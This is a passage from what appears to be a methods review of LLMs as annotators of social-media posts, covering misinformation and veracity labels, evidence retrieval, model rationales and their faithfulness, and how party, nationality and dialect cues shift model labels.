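| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 78.3% | 5 of 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 72.3% | 8 of 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.4% | 11 of 17 |

Labeling every post as misinformation gives higher accuracy and F1 than any of the annotators achieved. GPT-4 Turbo and the students scored higher than the other annotators mainly because they labeled more posts as misinformation. If accurate posts and misinformation counted equally, GPT-3.5 would rank first, although 17 accurate posts are too few for a reliable ranking. In a separate test of prompts, GPT-4 Turbo reached 72.1% accuracy when it reasoned step by step, the same as labeling every post as misinformation.

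The comparison also favours the students, because Wojtczak and colleagues selected the 18 panel members partly for their accuracy on the same labels. The study therefore does not show that people recognise misinformation better than these models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

The individual errors are more informative. One post promoted raw vegetable juice as a treatment for serious illness. The students tended to call it misinformation because the claim lacked scientific support and might discourage people from seeking medical care. The model treated it as a personal story. A codebook rule on whether personal testimony counts as a factual claim could settle such cases.

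### Labels that only resemble veracity

Some studies of "misinformation" do not assess whether claims are true. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), for example, six models, all at temperature zero, each labelled nearly 100,000 posts on X about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 of the posts, and the researchers used the majority label from three workers as the reference.

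| Label | Kappa between two workers (average) | Kappa between a model and the workers' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

The models look better than the workers in both rows, partly because scoring against a majority vote raises their figures, as it did in the political-science tasks. On average, majority votes among three models found about 85% of the posts that the workers had marked as speculation. Kappa was still low because the models applied the label so often. Across the full collection, individual models marked between 33% and 59% of posts this way.

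These labels describe how a post argues, which does not determine whether it is true, since an alleged secret plot may turn out to exist and a sober claim may be false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cannot be compared directly with fact-checking labels. Because the labels do not depend on truth, the models could assign them without knowing who won the election. Five of the six could not have learned the result from training, because their training data ended before the posts were written.

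The workers' politics also affected the reference labels. Of the five labels, speculation was the most strongly associated with ideology, though still fairly weakly. The same models would probably have scored somewhat differently with a different mix of workers.

### When models choose the test posts

The cancer study shows how much the choice of test posts can affect a score. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used 400 test posts on which four other models had agreed, flagging half as misinformation.

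Their published figures allow an estimate of the effect. The kappa between the models' consensus and the experts' final labels was 0.78, which implies that the half of the posts flagged by the consensus contained all but two or three of the 161 misinformation posts, along with about 40 false alarms. An annotator that copied the consensus would therefore have found about 98% of the misinformation and cleared about 83% of the other posts. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, the two classifiers the researchers selected, had almost exactly the same scores.

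The test thus rewarded agreement with other models. Old and new models also scored almost the same on it. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached a weighted F1 of 0.891, and GPT-5.5, released almost two years later, reached 0.896.

The two selected classifiers seemed nearly interchangeable on the test posts, but not on the full collection. The test figures below are calculated from the classifiers' published error rates and exclude ten posts that the researchers reserved as prompt examples.

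| | Test posts | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 390 | 133,813 |
| Flagged by at least one classifier | 196 | 4,883 |
| Share of these flagged by both | 96% | 35% |

The selection probably inflated the 98% recall, but it also raised the false-alarm rate. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless posts in the test set, because it contained an unusually high share of harmless posts that four models had misclassified. In the full collection, each classifier flagged less than 3% of all posts, so the false-alarm rate there must be far lower.

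For their later analysis, Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept only the 1,730 posts that both classifiers had flagged. This is cautious, but no expert checked a sample of the 3,153 posts on which the classifiers disagreed. Labelling a few hundred of those, along with a random sample of posts that neither flagged, would show how much misinformation is missed by requiring both classifiers to agree. Estimating how common misinformation is requires further corrections, which a later section covers.

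### Retrieving evidence

A model with web access can check claims that are missing from its training data. Wack and colleagues ran such a pipeline on their 2,250 vaccine posts:

1. Software extracted the text from screenshots of the posts.
2. GPT-4.1 mini decided whether each post made any factual claims and listed them separately. It found 4,765 claims in 2,169 posts.
3. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with web search results and labelled it true, false or uncertain, with a confidence score.
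4. GPT-5 checked the claim again if the first verdict was uncertain or had low confidence.

The congestion-charge post would yield three claims: that the council scrapped the charge, that the charge lasted two years, and that traffic did not fall. A search might confirm the first two on the council's website and find traffic counts that contradict the third. The researcher then needs a rule for labelling the whole post, which is false if one false claim is enough but true if the label follows the majority of claims.

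The pipeline labelled 72.4% of the vaccine posts false, 16.9% true and 7.2% uncertain, and found no factual claim in the rest. Volunteers had flagged every post as misleading, so the pipeline agreed with them about 72% of the time. This is not an accuracy rate, because either side could be wrong about the other posts. Wack and colleagues used the verdicts to check whether posts that seemed hard to verify were more likely to be true. They found no significant evidence of this, though the pipeline took longer to process those posts and its confidence was slightly lower.

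Search also brings back the problem of published answers, because it may find a fact-check of the claim being tested. This helps if the researcher only wants correct labels, but to estimate performance on claims that have not been fact-checked, the researcher should block fact-checking sites and pages published after the post. Saving the search results lets others see what evidence the model had, since a later search may return different pages.

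The quality of the evidence also matters. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models struggled to choose the correct rating from PolitiFact's six, which range from "True" to "Pants on Fire", but selected evidence could improve their answers. Exact agreement is difficult with six ratings, because confusing two neighbouring ratings counts as an error even if the model correctly judges that the claim is mostly wrong.

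During breaking news, good evidence may not exist yet, and a model that searches the web may find mostly the rumours it is supposed to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a flood of AI-generated footage and recycled war images during the conflict. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers to users who asked about this material.

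### When "unverified" is the right label

"Unverified" is the right label when the evidence available at a stated date does not settle a factual claim. A joke or an opinion gets the label "no factual claim" instead. A model's lack of evidence is not enough to make a claim unverified, because the evidence may exist where the model cannot access it.

Forcing a model to answer "true" or "false" hides which claims it can't judge. Suppose a model can correctly classify 60 of 80 settled claims but does no better than chance on the other 20. If it must choose, it will get about ten of those right and score about 70 out of 80, or 88%. If it may answer "unverified" for those 20, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, although every true-or-false verdict it gives is correct. Researchers should therefore report how many claims the model labeled true or false and how often those labels were right.

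Unsettled claims distort the score in a different way. A model that must answer "true" or "false" will get every one of them wrong. If the researcher removes them from the test, the score no longer applies to a real collection of posts, in which many claims are unsettled.

In an early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Shehata and colleagues tested several answer formats on RumourEval. They used a temperature of 0.8, which had worked best in trials, and gave the models no search results. These are the accuracies for prompts without examples.

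| Permitted answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.679 | 0.714 |
| True, false or unverified | 0.643 | 0.393 |
| First verified or unverified, then true or false | 0.429 | 0.357 |

GPT-4 went from the best model to the worst when it could also answer "unverified". It chose that answer far too often, judged against the reference labels. But its instructions were to choose "true" or "false" only if sources verified the answer, and it had no sources to consult, so many of its "unverified" answers may have been reasonable.

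The scoring also differed between formats. Under the competition's rules for the true-or-false version, systems were meant to signal an unverifiable rumour by answering with zero confidence, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. The test also had only 28 rumours. GPT-4's best score, 20 out of 28, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.85, which includes the 0.571 that the researchers report for always choosing the most common label.

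Hindsight also complicates the comparison. One rumour in the dataset was that Vladimir Putin had died. Someone reading it at the time might reasonably have called it unverified, but any model trained on later news has been exposed to evidence that it was false. Researchers who want to know what a careful reader could have concluded at the time should date their reference labels and give the model only evidence from before that date. Those who want to know whether the claim was true should let both the human coders and the model use everything published since.

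## What written rationales are used for

Researchers who only want to count posts need just the labels. Those who also ask for rationales use them in five main ways, and only the last requires the rationale to be faithful.

| Use | What the rationale must do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps in a codebook | Reveal a reading of the rules that the researcher had missed | Rewrite the rule and label the posts again |
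| Choosing labels for human review | Look different when the label is wrong | Compare error rates in flagged and unflagged posts |
| Persuading a reviewer or reader | Convince people | See whether people change their minds |
| Training another model | Improve that model's labels | Test the trained model on new posts |
| Accounting for a decision | Report what influenced the label | Change the post or the reasoning and see whether the label changes |

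### Finding gaps in a codebook

Suppose a model labels a post "against" the congestion charge and writes, "The author is angry that the charge applies on Sundays." The codebook may not specify whether disliking one detail of a policy counts as opposing it. If so, the rationale helps the researcher find that gap even if the Sunday complaint had no effect on the label, because a human coder could interpret the rule the same way. The researcher can test whether a clearer rule would change the model's labels by running the model again with that rule.

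In *Council of LLMs*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning models gave when they misclassified propaganda in news articles and posts on X. The models tended to find too much propaganda, and were especially sensitive to loaded language, name-calling and expressions of doubt. A codebook for this task would probably benefit from a rule for distinguishing propaganda from insults that are just rude.

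Reading only the rationales for wrong labels misses cases where annotators choose the same label for different reasons. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe sometimes found this in the 1,415 explanations they collected for *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. The explanations came from people who had labelled 122 items for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two coders may also choose a broad label such as "neutral" for different reasons, and their agreement then hides an unclear rule.

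Model rationales may reveal fewer of these differences than human ones. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, gave models the same NLI instructions that human annotators had followed. Groups of models could produce a spread of labels similar to people's, but they also made idiosyncratic judgments and disagreed in different patterns. Their explanations were longer than the human ones and varied much less in style. The reasons they gave could still vary, but researchers should not assume that twenty model rationales cover the readings that twenty human coders would have.

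### Choosing labels for human review

Checking 100,000 labels by hand is impractical, so researchers try to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a common workflow in which a model labels the items, a verifier scores how likely each label is to be correct, and people relabel a selection chosen using those scores. The score may come from a second model or from the first model's token probabilities. *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025) describes a version in which the first model also writes rationales. Explanations can also help find mistakes in existing labels, which is the aim of *Evade* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025).

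A rationale is useful here if it tends to look different when the label is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) found such a difference. DeepSeek-R1, at temperature zero, labelled texts and explained its labels. Patil also trained a simple classifier that weights each word for or against each label, and used it to pick up to five supporting and five contradicting words in each text. The table shows the share of those words mentioned in the explanations.

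| Texts | Supporting words, right label | Supporting words, wrong label | Contradicting words, right label | Contradicting words, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of films, companies and so on | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Explanations for wrong labels cited more contradicting words in all three collections. However, the measure may produce part of this pattern. As Patil describes the calculation, words support or contradict the simple classifier's label, which may not be the LLM's. For example, the classifier might correctly label a news story about a football club selling shares "business", while the LLM wrongly labels it "sport". If the LLM's explanation cites "club" and "match" as evidence for "sport", those words count as contradicting.

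The difference is also small for any single text, at about half a word out of five for news. Before relying on such a signal, a researcher should check on human-labelled posts that it finds more errors than either random selection or the token probabilities. Patil notes that the results do not measure faithfulness, because the important words come from a different classifier.

Model output can also reveal human mistakes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labels what a text reveals about its speaker. Its annotators missed that the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian, but the model caught it. An expert then reviewed texts on which the annotators and the model disagreed. Reviewing only disagreements saves a lot of reading, but the expert never sees mistakes that the annotators and the model share.

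### Persuading a reviewer or reader

A convincing rationale can change a person's label without making it more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowd workers to label short news extracts as left, centre or right. For each of three extracts, workers chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, and then labelled the extract again. Half of the workers got a one-sentence explanation and half got three detailed points. The reference label was the political leaning that AllSides, a media-rating organisation, assigns to the outlet.

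| | Before AI help | After AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o | 61% | 72% |
| Agreement with the reference label | 47% | 47% |
| Agreement with the reference label when GPT-4o matched it | 68% | 76% |
| Agreement with the reference label when GPT-4o did not match it | 26% | 18% |

People became more confident, but their accuracy did not rise. Those who saw detailed explanations changed 37 of their 186 labels, compared with 14 of 186 for those who saw brief ones. In the detailed group, 14 changes made a label match the reference and 14 replaced a matching label with a non-matching one. In the brief group, there were five of each. The other changes replaced one non-matching label with another.

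The explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad either. When participants had first disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its label in 27% of the cases where it matched the reference and 31% of the cases where it did not (calculated from the published counts). GPT-4o matched the reference on only 49% of the tasks. A more accurate model would probably have raised people's accuracy, but only because they followed it, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

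The reference labels are imperfect, since a left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report, but two trained researchers agreed with them on 90% and 82% of the articles. More importantly, nobody saw the label without an explanation, and nobody labelled the extract a second time without AI help. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the label, and some of the added confidence may have come from rereading. GPT-4o also gave different labels in the brief and detailed versions for eight of the 60 articles, although excluding these made little difference to the result.

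### Why a coder who has seen the rationale is not an independent check

Human labels can test a model because people and models make mistakes for partly separate reasons. Reading the model's rationale before choosing a label weakens that independence, just as seeing a suggested label does. In the news experiment, participants' agreement with GPT-4o rose by about ten percentage points, although neither they nor the model had become more accurate. Participants also agreed more with one another afterwards (alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.28), so agreement between two coders who have read the same rationale is not good evidence that their labels are correct either.

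A label suggested by a model can strongly influence human annotators even without a rationale. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 crowd workers, some of whom saw suggested labels but no rationales. In the main task, they labelled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of workers who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against those of workers who had. The workers who saw suggestions did not fail significantly more of the questions that checked their understanding, so simple inattention is an unlikely explanation.

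The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the quotes. With the suggestions, the workers found 19 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with four without them.

Research teams show coders the model's labels mainly to save time, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer when they could not see the model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers let them see the labels for the rest of the work. Schroeder and colleagues found no time savings, though their assisted workers also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

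As a simple safeguard, *WhoSaidIt* records each coder's label before revealing the model's output. The researcher can then measure agreement with the first labels and still use the rationales to correct mistakes. The revised labels may be better data, but they should not be used as an independent test of the model whose rationales influenced them.

### Training another model

Rationales can improve another model's labels even when they do not describe how anyone reached the original labels. In *AnnoLLM* (2023), researchers gave a model examples with their correct labels, asked it to explain why each label was right, and put the explanations into the prompt for new items. When the model wrote the explanations without knowing the correct labels, later performance on one task fell by about three points.

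Rationales do not have to match human ones closely either. In *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella (2025) took 100 posts that Llama 3.1 had labelled for stance, some correctly and some incorrectly, and asked it for the words that best supported each label. Three annotators also marked the supporting words. The model's choices matched theirs with an F1 of 0.617, or about six shared words in ten if both sides marked equally many. Part of the mismatch may arise because Llama had to choose one best passage, while a post can contain several that support the label. The score measures how closely the model's choice of words resembles a person's, but the label may have depended on words that neither marked.

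The team found this match too low, so they asked Llama for every passage that could support any stance and trained a separate system to choose among them. For example, a post by someone who used to oppose nuclear power but now wants it "in the mix" contains passages for both sides. On a set of newspaper comments, the new system reached a macro-F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for Llama trained on the task. The system also compared the passages with other texts, so the rationales may not explain all of the improvement.

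For veracity, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, used three large Qwen3 models to write step-by-step rationales for about 316,000 fact-checked claims. They wanted to train small models on rationales with few useless steps, so they measured how much each step contributed:

contribution = log P(label | claim and full rationale) − log P(label | claim and rationale without the step)

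Suppose a model gives the label "fake" a probability of 0.90 after reading the full rationale. If removing the step about traffic counts lowers that probability to 0.80, the step contributes log(0.90/0.80), or about 0.12. If removing a remark about exclamation marks raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.92, the remark contributes about −0.02.

Even in rationales for correct labels, about 43% of the steps contributed negatively. The best two steps were sufficient on their own in only 2.8% of these rationales, and four or fewer steps were sufficient in 12.9%. This test was strict, because the selected steps had to make the label at least as probable as the full rationale did. Wang, Miao and colleagues measured the contributions on the small model they were about to train, not on the large models that wrote the rationales. A step that was useless to the small model might still have influenced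 the large one, so the method does not test faithfulness, although it is a sensible way to choose training material.

The next table gives the average accuracy of a model with four billion parameters on four test sets, calculated from the published results.

| Training material | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Labels only | 58.3% |
| All rationales that reached the correct label | 75.8% |
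| About a third as many, selected for useful steps | 83.1% |

The comparison with labels alone probably exaggerates the value of rationales. Training on labels alone made the model worse than no training, and worse than answering "real" every time (64.4%), so something seems to have gone wrong in that training. The gain from selecting better rationales is more convincing, because the same large models wrote both sets and the better set was smaller.

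### Accounting for a decision

Sometimes the rationale has to explain why the model gave a post its label. A user may ask why a platform removed a post, or a researcher may want to claim in a paper that the model based its labels on what people wrote and not on their political party. These uses require a faithful rationale, and neither a correct label nor a convincing reason shows that it is faithful.

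In the earlier example, the rationale for the congestion-charge post cited the author's words and left out the party. Either the words or the party may have driven the label, and the model could cite the words in both cases because they are in the post. If it would write this rationale 95% of the time in both cases, reading the rationale does not change the odds of one explanation over the other. Knowing that the label is correct does not help decide between them, because a post that deserves its label usually contains good reasons for it, whether or not the model used them.

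Models can also write reasons for labels they did not choose, as in *AnnoLLM*. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) gave models pairs of sentences that already had an NLI label and had them explain that label. The prompt can also influence which reasons appear. In the news experiment, the prompt for detailed explanations suggested discussing the publication's usual political bias, although the researchers had not told GPT-4o which publication it was. A comment about the publication in one of those explanations might therefore reflect the prompt more than anything that affected the label.

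Readability is no better a guide to how a model chose its label. Wang, Miao and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model rate the readability of rationales from 1 to 5. On one set of claims, gpt-oss-120b scored 4.00 with 65% accuracy, and their own small model scored 4.20 with 85% accuracy. If readability scores barely differ between a model that is often wrong and one that is usually right, they are unlikely to show which part of a post, or which fact about its author, produced a label.

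A rationale that does not mention the party is evidence that the party had no effect on the label only if the model usually mentions the party when the party does have an effect. To check whether it does, researchers have to change the party, keep the post the same, and compare the labels and rationales.

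## Cues that change a label when the post's content stays the same

A cue is information, such as the author's party, that can change a post's label while the message stays the same. When researchers change only the cue, models' labels change in response to party, nationality and dialect. In one experiment that had also been run on people, the models responded more strongly than the people did.

### Party labels on identical statements

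In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten human coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names and randomly inserted the name of one of four parties, or none. A coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", or the same sentence beginning "We Greens". The coder then labeled the statement's view of immigration and multiculturalism as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear.

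In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement with each of the four parties named in turn, and also with no party named. The researchers set the temperature to zero, ran each version ten times and used each model's most common label.

The Llama models were almost perfectly consistent across the ten runs, with an alpha close to 1. The OpenAI models were less consistent. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average alpha of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Consistency did not depend on the party named.

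The labels themselves changed when a statement named a party. The table shows how much each party's name changed the probability of each label, in percentage points, compared with the same statements without a party. The People's Party row and the Freedom Party's "neutral" figure are calculated from the published results.

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
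| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | about −2 | about 0 | about +2 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The effect of the People's Party label was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements. The other effects were significant whether or not it did.

When no party was named, the models labelled roughly 42% of the statements positive. That share rose to 56% when the statements were attributed to the Greens and fell to 26% when they were attributed to the Freedom Party. A researcher who used these labels to compare the two parties would report a gap of 30 percentage points, although the 200 statements were the same for both.

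Human coders also judged statements more positively when attributed to the Greens and more negatively when attributed to the Freedom Party. The original paper's abstract reports the opposite effect for the Freedom Party, probably by mistake, since the reanalysed data show a negative effect. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect on human coders.

Party names also affected human coders less than they affected the models. In the earlier version of the paper, the Green label made "positive" 22 points more likely among human coders and 45.6 points more likely among the models for a typical statement. The 45.6 is much higher than the 13.9 in the table because it describes a middling statement that the models would otherwise probably call neutral, while the 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including clear ones that a party name hardly affects.

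Party names affected the labels of ambiguous statements most. When GPT-4o had labelled a statement neutral without a party name, adding the Social Democrats' name changed the label to positive in 18% of cases and never to negative. Human coders' labels changed in both directions about equally often. When a statement already sounded negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models labelled it negative almost every time, while human coders did so 80% of the time.

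Overall agreement with the human coders was modest, with an alpha of 0.56 for Llama 3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the Llama models, agreement was similar whichever party the statement named. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.68 on statements that named the Social Democrats but 0.37 on those that named the Freedom Party. A validation that reports one figure for all parties would not show this difference.

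Vallejo Vera and Driggers then told the models not to take the party into account. The labels still shifted by similar amounts, and those for the Greens and Social Democrats became even more positive. Raising the temperature to 1 or 1.25 did not remove the effect either. The systematic differences between parties disappeared only when the models labeled 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues. A party's name seems to matter mainly when the party has a well-known position on the topic.

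The experiment used German sentences from manifestos and models from 2024 or earlier. Social-media posts are often shorter and more ambiguous, which might make a party label more influential, but the experiment did not test this.

### Named speakers and nationalities

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, took 1,075 real posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and replaced the names of the leaders and parties with placeholders. They then gave each post to a newer open model, gpt-oss-20b, at temperature zero, once with no author and once under each leader's name. Naming an author changed between 30% and 35% of the model's responses. On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), average support fell by 0.10 when the named author was Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 when it was Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party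 VOX.

However, the model was playing invented citizens and reporting whether they would support each message, not coding the posts' stance. It was also told to treat the named author as real. The largest falls came from implausible pairings, such as a post written on the government's behalf under an opposition leader's name. The experiment shows that an author's name can change a model's reaction to a real post, but a stance annotator reading the same posts might be affected less, or differently.

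*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) varied the stated author's nationality. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the other nine named a person or a model as the author.

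Without a source, average agreement was mostly above 90%. It fell in all four models when they were told that "a person from China" had written the text. The fall was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at 6.2 points. On international politics the differences between models were much greater:

| Model | Change in agreement when the author was "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
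| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person, so a general bias against Chinese authors does not explain all the results. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and rate a statement lower when it does not match that position.

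A later experiment on newer models supports the idea that the fit between source and argument matters. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered study in which models rated the strength of short policy arguments. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, a student group, but 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same under both names (0.72 and 0.74), so it was not simply marking CODEPINK down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed source effects that depended on the argument. The older GPT-4o showed only small source effects, so newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to the source.

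Names inside a post can also affect its label. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. Seven models, run at temperature zero, then labelled the sentiment towards the politician. The correct label did not depend on the name, but the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. Larger models had stronger biases. Replacing the real names with invented but plausible ones made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

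### Dialect and ordinary authors' names

People's names and writing style can suggest who they are. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested how 19 models respond to both cues, using temperature zero where possible.

In the first experiment, models answered yes-or-no questions about people who introduced themselves in a few bland sentences that differed only in the first name. Most effects were small. Names associated with Black Americans raised the share of people judged aggressive by 1.2 points on average. The share rose in 18 of the 19 models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The largest average effect favoured the minority group, with Arab names raising the share of people judged hireable by 7.6 points.

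Dialect had far larger effects. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules, keeping the meaning the same. The AAVE versions were 77 points less likely to be judged professional in tone, 15 points more likely to be judged angry and 9 points more likely to be judged toxic.

Unlike a party label, a dialect is part of the wording, so the two texts in each pair differ. Human coders did not label the pairs for comparison. Many people might also call standard English more "professional", because the word is conventionally associated with that dialect. The extra "toxic" labels are harder to defend, because the writer makes the same complaint in both versions.

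*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models associated tweets in African American Vernacular English with more negative traits than standard-English tweets with the same intent. The difference grew when a model judged the two versions together. Researchers who put many posts into one prompt to save money should therefore check whether doing so changes the labels.

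Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse for some traits. People have reacted in the opposite way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators became less likely to label a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect. They presumably took some words as ordinary usage instead of insults, which probably improved their labels.

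### A model's own political leaning

A model's learned political associations can distort its labels even when researchers don't vary a cue. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared the labels of left, centre or right that AllSides experts and several models gave to 9,830 news articles. Llama 3.3 70B also scored how positively each article treated topics such as Donald Trump. Chatterjee coded left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, then estimated how much an article's label moved to the right when its coverage of Trump was one standard deviation more positive.

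| Source of the ideology labels | Estimated shift to the right |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.043 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained for the task | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, not trained for the task | 0.106 |

Models not trained for the task, including a version of GPT-4o-mini, generally overstated such effects two- to threefold, but they got the direction right on the six topics where the human labels also showed a significant effect. A researcher could therefore rely on these models' labels to find that favourable coverage of Trump makes an article seem more right-wing, but not to measure by how much.

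Chatterjee did not edit the articles, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Llama also produced the sentiment scores, which may have made them match its own ideology labels too closely. This match cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's overstatement.

On tweets about abortion, the distortion can be large enough to turn a majority into a minority. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), human coders labeled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion. With a neutral prompt, Mistral and Qwen each gave that label to 43.9%, and Zephyr, another open model, gave it to 27.9%. All three used "none" too often. They may avoid assigning strong positions on a sensitive subject, or they may require a more explicit statement than the coders did. The result is weak evidence of a left-wing or right-wing leaning, because most of the tweets were against abortion.

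*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined comments on German political parties' TikTok videos. Every set of model labels showed a higher rate of anti-immigrant comments for the centre-right CDU/CSU than for the far-right AfD. The labels from crowd workers, who annotated 5,000 of the comments, did not show this. The researchers suggest that CDU/CSU videos often deal with migration policy and attract comments about it from both sides. If so, the models may have treated migration as a topic as a sign of hostility, but only an experiment that varied the topic or party could confirm this.

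One proposed remedy is to adjust a model's scores for "left", "centre" and "right" before it picks a label. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy on political tweets for several models, including Llama 3 and Qwen. The adjustment fits the model to a particular set of annotators, including any leaning they have.

### When using a cue is an error

Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." From a left-wing party this probably means helping them, and from a far-right party it probably means keeping them out. Knowing the party can help a coder understand the sentence, so a model that takes the party into account is not necessarily making a mistake.

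Whether the party of a post's author should affect the label depends on what the label is meant to measure. If the codebook defines the label as the author's position, the party is legitimate evidence about an ambiguous statement, but if the label covers only what the text expresses, identical texts must get identical labels. When a researcher compares parties using labels that depend on the party, that dependence will produce some of the difference.

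An annotator that relies on a cue that is right on average can also miss the people a study is about. Suppose 100 supporters of a party that opposes the congestion charge post "The council needs to sort out the congestion charge." Eighty want it abolished and 20 want it properly enforced. An annotator that goes by the party will label all 100 posts "against" and be right about 80, while guessing would get only about 50 right. But a study that used these labels to look for supporters who disagree with their party would find none.

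The source can be useful evidence of a claim's veracity when nobody can check the claim directly. Loi adds that people may deserve more credence when they argue against their expected position, because they can lose something by doing so. Claude Sonnet 4 made a similar inference in an exploratory test. It rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public borrowing 0.75 instead of 0.65 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician associated with fiscal restraint. The inference was reasonable, but the attribution was invented, so Lindner had risked no such loss.

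Loi recommends judging separately whether a source would really have made an argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. A codebook can similarly use separate labels for source credibility and the truth of the claim.

The codebook should therefore state which information about the author counts for each label. Human coders need to see that information too. It is safest to leave any other information about the author out of the prompt, since telling the models to ignore the party did not work. The model may still infer the author from the text. In the Spanish study, Abascal's posts averaged −0.35 without a name and Sánchez's averaged 0.47, which may reflect such inference or simply what the posts said. Dialect is harder to remove than a name or party, because removing it means rewriting the post.

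### Whether the rationales named the cue

If changing the cue changes the label by more than it varies between identical runs, the cue has influenced the label. That influence alone does not show whether the model would mention the cue in its rationale, and most of these studies did not collect and read rationales.

| Study | What varied | Were rationales collected and read? |
|---|---|---|
| Vallejo Vera and Driggers | Party named in a statement | None reported |
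| Yeste and colleagues | Leader named as a post's author | Short free-text answers collected but not analysed |
| Germani and Spitale | Named source of a statement | Collected for every rating, with selected examples discussed |
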